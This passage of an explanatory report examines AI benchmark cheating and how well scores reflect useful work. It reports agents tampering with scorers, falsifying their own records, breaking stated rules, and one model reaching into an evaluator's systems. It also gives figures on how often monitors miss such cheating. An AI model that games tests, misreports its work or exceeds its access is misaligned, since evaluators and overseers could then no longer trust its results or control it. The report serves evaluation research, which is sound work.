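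The agents therefore tried to deceive a check that didn't exist. They divided up the work of replacing the target software, altering their own records and tampering with the scorer, and this led to the attack on Hugging Face. METR concluded that their main motive seemed to be to find out how the scorer worked, rather than to steal answers. Reinforcement learning on verifiers would be expected to encourage that interest in the scorer, though METR did not investigate training.

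Agents had falsified small parts of about 7% of the records that METR evaluated. There were more than a thousand very long records, so METR had to leave much of the reading to AI agents that were often unreliable. METR's account of the main events draws on both the messages and the agents' written reasoning, but the exact counts are less certain.

### What testers can do

Reviewing successful runs is the most direct remedy, because failed cheating doesn't raise a score. AISI reviews the records by hand before it publishes results on a model's abilities. Manual review is slow, and automatic monitors miss a lot of cheating. On ImpossibleBench, two Claude models used as monitors caught 86 to 89% of cheating on short programs but only 42 to 65% on the SWE-bench tasks. Some cheating went undetected because the model had explained its code as keeping compatibility with older versions.

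In the July audit, 78 of the 210 passes involved cheating. A monitor with a 60% detection rate would have caught about 47 of those and missed 31. If it raised no false alarms, it would have cleared 163 passes, 19% of which involved cheating.

Asking the model is even less reliable. In AISI's experiments, models described their cheating as wrong less than half the time, and their written reasoning often didn't mention it. Comparing two methods of review can at least show whether either is missing cases. METR checked an older Claude model both by inspecting unusually high scores and by using a monitor. The two methods found five cases in total, but only two of those were found by both.

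A reviewer who finds cheating still has to decide how to score it, and Sol's three horizons show how much the result can depend on that choice. It is usually best to close the loophole and run the task again, because then the reviewer doesn't have to guess what the model would have done without cheating.

Testers can close many loopholes in advance by keeping the grader and the answers out of the agent's reach. When Zhong and colleagues hid the tests, cheating on ImpossibleBench fell almost to zero, but the models also solved fewer of the ordinary tasks. Letting models read the tests but not change them restored most of the honest performance, though it did not stop other kinds of cheating. Wang and colleagues used BenchJack to repair four benchmarks and cut the share of tasks it could cheat on from nearly 100% to under 10%. The same system made the attacks and checked the repairs, so a different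 attacker might find more loopholes.

Test environments are hard to isolate because many tasks need some outside connection. CAISI allowed internet access on SWE-bench so that agents could install software, and some agents used that access to read later versions of the code. In the Hugging Face incident, the agents found one another through a shared service for installing software.

Clearer instructions are easy to add, but how well they work varies greatly between models and tasks. Telling o3 not to cheat made little difference on one of METR's tasks in 2025. It still planned to cheat in 14 of 20 runs when the prompt said the work would help scientists and have real-world consequences. On ImpossibleBench's short puzzles, stricter instructions cut GPT-5's cheating from 92% to 1%, but o3 still cheated in 33% of cases.

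In the July audit, a simple rule reduced the share of runs with attempted cheating from 33.0% to 18.6%, and a list of forbidden actions with a threat of automatic failure reduced it to 8.5%. Even with the list, eight models passed at least one puzzle by cheating. Searches for solutions fell from 161 runs to 25, but runs in which a model looked for the flag in its own test environment rose from 15 to 20. In seven runs, the model mentioned the rule and then broke it. A rule is still useful because it makes clear whether looking something up counts as cheating.

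Testers should also remove impossible tasks and give the model an alternative to cheating on any that remain. When Zhong and colleagues let models stop and ask for a person's help, GPT-5's cheating fell from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%, with only a small loss in performance on ordinary tasks. The option reduced cheating much less in Claude Opus 4.1. One of the worst cases AISI has seen began with a task made impossible by a setup mistake. The model ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's test systems, which set off a security alert.

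Developers could instead penalize models during training whenever a monitor catches them cheating. METR warned in 2025 that this also rewards cheating that the monitor can't see. In its post on Sol, METR was somewhat reassured by how openly the model misbehaved, and wrote that it could become more worried if later models misbehaved much less. The tracker's score alone can't show whether a rate as low as 0.8% means that a model is more honest or better at hiding its cheating.

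## Comparing scores with useful work

A model can score high on questions it has never seen, without gaming the test, and still produce work that people can't use. Automatic tests cover only what a program can check, but most work must also meet other standards. Researchers therefore compare scores with expert judgment, the time people save, and the final output of organizations.

### Reviewing code that passed its tests

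Open-source projects have maintainers, programmers who decide which changes to merge into the shared code. They consider whether a change works, and also whether it has its own tests, documentation and a style that other people can follow.

METR's *Research Update* (2025) compared automatic tests with this fuller standard on 18 tasks from two large projects. The tasks had taken the projects' own programmers 1.3 hours on average. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the hidden tests in 38% of attempts, give or take 19 points. METR's researchers then reviewed one attempt on each of 15 tasks and judged that none was ready to merge. Of the four that had passed the hidden tests, all lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor or missing documentation, and one didn't correctly do what the task asked.

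Four solutions are too few to estimate a rate. If half of all passing solutions were fit to merge, a sample of four would still contain none about one time in 16.

In March 2026, METR (2026) published a larger study with actual maintainers. Four maintainers from three SWE-bench Verified projects reviewed 296 solutions that five models had written for 95 of the benchmark's 500 tasks. Of these solutions, 265 had passed the benchmark's tests. The maintainers also reviewed 47 of the original human fixes, and nobody told them which code came from a model. They accepted only 68% of the human fixes, although the projects had originally merged all of them.

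METR divided the models' acceptance rates by the 68% to allow for the maintainers' strictness. For example, if a model passes the tests on 70 out of 100 tasks and maintainers accept its code on 30, its adjusted score is 30 divided by 0.68, or 44%, and the gap shrinks from 40 points to 26. Across the five models, the adjustment reduced the average gap from 34.9 points to 24.2. Even with the adjustment, maintainers would have turned down about half of the solutions that passed.

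The gap is well established for these models, but its size depends heavily on just 47 human fixes. With so few, the true acceptance rate for human code could be anywhere from about 55% to 81%, and METR's error estimates don't include this uncertainty. In the example, the gap could therefore be anywhere from 15 to 33 points. There was also some sign that the gap was widening, since the maintainers' scores rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than the test scores. That difference fell to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1, when METR counted only models that were the best at their release.

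The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025, so the gap may be quite different now. Repeating the study for every new model would take many hours of maintainers' time. Developers could train a model judge to imitate the maintainers and use its verdicts as a reward, but a model trained on that reward might learn to write tidy code with well-hidden faults. METR thinks maintainers may change their standards as agents write more of the code they review.

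### Why a score can be too low

Code that a maintainer rejects can still be useful. METR estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to finish each of the four solutions that had passed the tests in the 2025 comparison, about a third of the time the tasks originally took. A yes-or-no decision doesn't measure that saving. The estimate is rough and leaves out the time spent instructing the agent.

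The models also worked under worse conditions than people do. They had one attempt, while a programmer normally revises a change after a maintainer comments on it. The 2025 comparison used a basic scaffold and little computing power. METR thinks better instructions could fix many of the problems the maintainers found, and it doesn't see the gap as a fixed limit on what models can do.

Tests can also reject good code, as OpenAI's audits of SWE-bench showed. To check for this in its own study, METR showed the maintainers 31 solutions that had failed the tests, covering 27 tasks. They found a valid solution to only one of those tasks. The sample is small, so the true share of such tasks could be as high as 19%.

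A model's unfinished code may save a programmer an hour, or fixing it may take longer than writing the code from scratch. Tests and merge decisions can't show which, so some researchers have timed people at work.

### Timing people with and without AI

Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, ran a randomized trial for METR. Sixteen programmers listed 246 real tasks on projects where they had worked for five years on average. A simulated coin flip then decided whether they could use AI on each task. The effect of AI was

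S = (average time with AI allowed) / (average time without AI) − 1

so a value of −50% would mean that AI halved the time. Choosing the tasks before the coin flip matters because AI can increase the number of lines or changes a programmer produces without increasing the work done. Measuring the time for a task chosen in advance avoids that problem.

The programmers took 19% longer with AI, with a 95% interval from 2% to 39%. They had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and after the trial they still believed it had cut it by 20%. Experts in economics and machine learning had predicted cuts of nearly 40%. The programmers mostly used Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, so the slowdown applies to older models, but the trial is still good evidence that people can badly misjudge how much AI helps them.

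METR began a second trial in August 2025 with 57 programmers and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) reported in February that ten programmers from the first trial took 18% less time with AI (interval from 38% less to 9% more). The 47 new programmers took 4% less (15% less to 9% more). Both intervals include zero change, but METR believes the results understate the true gain because of who took part and which tasks they chose.

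Many programmers no longer wanted to do half their work without AI, and some refused to join METR's study. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50. Between 30 and 50% of those who took part said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI.

Suppose a programmer has eight tasks that each take two hours with or without AI, and two that each take 20 hours without it and two hours with it. AI cuts the total from 56 hours to 20, a saving of 64%. If the programmer withholds the two long tasks from a trial, the trial will measure no saving.

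Time was also harder to record, because some people worked on something else while an agent was running. One programmer finished none of the tasks they were assigned to do without AI. METR concluded that AI was probably speeding up programmers by early 2026, but that its data were only very weak evidence of how much. Asking people how much AI helps them is a poor substitute for measuring it. In a survey of 349 technical workers that METR published in May 2026, the median estimate was that AI had made their work 1.4 to 2 times as valuable, and METR gave reasons to doubt that the effect was so large.

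A newer design gives everyone AI and randomizes which model they use. In a METR pilot, people had eight hours to make a training script run faster, with either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (METR, November 2026) reports that people using Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to match what those using Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, making them 1.8 times as fast.

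Nobody in the pilot had to give up AI, so people had less reason to refuse to take part. But the pilot compared two models rather than work with and without AI, and it covered only one task, whose result is easy to measure. Using the same task for every new model would make the results comparable, but developers could also train their models on that task.

A model that does well on well-defined tests doesn't always help people with their work. *Can AI Agents Help Robotic Engineers?* (2026) reports a two-day test in industry in which an agent did not help developers finish more tasks, finish faster or write programs that worked better. Earlier experiments had shown that a language model could do key steps of such tasks, yet the agent did worst on the tasks closest to those experiments. The developers' inexperience with agents was a major factor, and the gap in code quality narrowed between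 the two days. A short trial may therefore underestimate the benefit to practiced users.

### From more code to more finished work

Saving time on one task doesn't necessarily increase what an organization produces. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) compared 718 firms that adopted AI coding tools at different times, using records up to March 2026. After firms adopted agents, their programmers added 30% more lines of code. But the number of issues they resolved, meaning pieces of work put into use, did not rise significantly, and the data rule out an increase above 12%.

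Checking the code had become the bottleneck. Reviews took longer, and reviewers sent back a larger share of changes for revision. The firms chose when to adopt the tools, so the comparison assumes that early and late adopters would have followed the same trend without them. The comparison is weaker causal evidence than a randomized trial, but it covers far more people and includes the effects of one person's work on another's.

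MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity* (2026) describes a similar pattern in a study by Demirer, Musolff and Yang, where the gains from AI were smaller at each step closer to the user. Developers using AI increased their coding activity by up to 180%, but their projects by only 50% and their releases by 30%. More apps reached the popular app stores, with no matching rise in downloads or user reviews.

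These findings are a reason for caution about Anthropic's report that its staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026) calculates from this figure that coding agents must have more than doubled the effective output of Anthropic's researchers. The calculation assumes that a line of code is worth as much as it was before 2025, but an agent that writes needlessly long code would raise the count without doing more useful work. Some of Kwa's colleagues at METR disagree with the conclusion.

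A company that wants to show a gain has many other measures to choose from. Wittig and Mailach reviewed research on coding assistants in *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results* (2026) and counted 187 measures of productivity or related outcomes. A typical study used five. They conclude that assistants can help, but that the evidence doesn't support a simple answer for every setting.

Measures closer to the final result are harder to inflate, but they take longer to collect. Anthropic's *Can coding agents accelerate social science?* (2026) describes a randomized trial that gave Claude Code to 400 social scientists who had not yet adopted coding agents. Six months later, these researchers had begun 14% more empirical projects than the control group, but they had not submitted or posted more papers. Many studies take longer than six months, so the extra projects may still lead to papers, or they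 may remain unfinished.

### Professional tasks graded by experts

Another approach is to give a model work that people are paid to do and have experts grade the result. OpenAI's GDPval, introduced in September 2025, has tasks from 44 occupations, such as preparing a legal brief or a nursing care plan. People with long experience in each occupation wrote the tasks. Graders from the same occupation compare the model's work with a human expert's, without knowing which is which. In the first results, the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, matched or beat the expert in just under half of the comparisons.

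The Remote Labor Index, published a month later by Scale AI and the Center for AI Safety, uses 240 projects that freelancers had already completed for pay, such as animations and architectural plans. Graders decide whether a reasonable client would accept the agent's work as at least as good as the freelancer's. In the first results, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of the projects.

Both scores are more than a year old, so they are weak evidence about current models. Comparing them is still useful because the models came from the same period. Most GDPval tasks have clear instructions and require one or a few documents. The freelance projects were usually longer and involved a wider range of files, and a single serious fault could make the result useless to the client. The score depends on which jobs the test includes, even when experts grade the work.

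More recently, Epoch AI tested six models on 11 tasks from its own staff's work, ranging from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). The models had to gather background information and use tools, and Epoch judged their work by the standards it sets for its employees. The two highest-scoring models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, earned 65% of the available points on average (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). The scoring rubric gives partial credit, so this doesn't mean that the models could do two thirds of the tasks in place of staff.

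Epoch then tested six newer models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of them met Epoch's standard for an employee, although two had the highest scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index. A model can therefore lead an index of benchmarks and still be unable to do this kind of job unaided. The evidence comes from a few tasks at one small research organization, and other employers may have lower standards or more routine work.

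Expert grading is expensive, and so is the human work used for comparison. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, calculates that timing one person on a 160-hour task would cost at least $8,000 at METR's minimum rate of $50 an hour. Lee adds that people may disagree about whether a long project was done well, as they already do when judging human employees. Testers can save money by using model judges, but the scores then include the judges' errors.

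Companies can also prepare for these tests by paying professionals to write similar assignments for training. That would do less harm than practice on multiple-choice questions, because a model that writes better legal briefs is more useful to lawyers. But training on graders' preferences, like training with a reward model, can't correct errors that the graders miss.

### Results that nobody had before

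An unsolved problem has no answer key, so a model can't have memorized a leaked solution. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model has helped solve long-standing open problems in mathematics. The Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis is even stronger evidence, because anyone with a large enough computer can check it without trusting the company or a grader who might be lenient.

A discovery proves that a model can succeed at least once, with whatever human guidance and computing power it had, but it doesn't show how often the model succeeds. A company that solved three of five open problems would have as many successes to announce as one that solved three of 5,000. Their success rates would be 60% and 0.06%, but outsiders couldn't calculate them unless the companies also reported their failures.

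Researchers could measure a success rate by publishing a list of open problems in advance and reporting every attempt. The list would soon stop being a useful test, because later models can learn each solution once somebody publishes it. The number of solved problems could also become a target, and a company could raise its count by choosing from the many questions that are open only because nobody has spent much time on them.

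Most of these successes are also in fields where results are easy to check. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) for March to June describes the same pattern in software. Agents completed projects that would take human experts days or weeks when progress was easy to verify, but were significantly weaker when the work required strategic judgment. In November, METR (2026) judged Claude Mythos 5.2 a substantial step above Claude Fable 5.1 on verifiable tasks, but thought the newer model was unlikely to be able to fully automate AI research.

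A solved conjecture is therefore strong evidence about mathematics and weaker evidence about work without a quick check.
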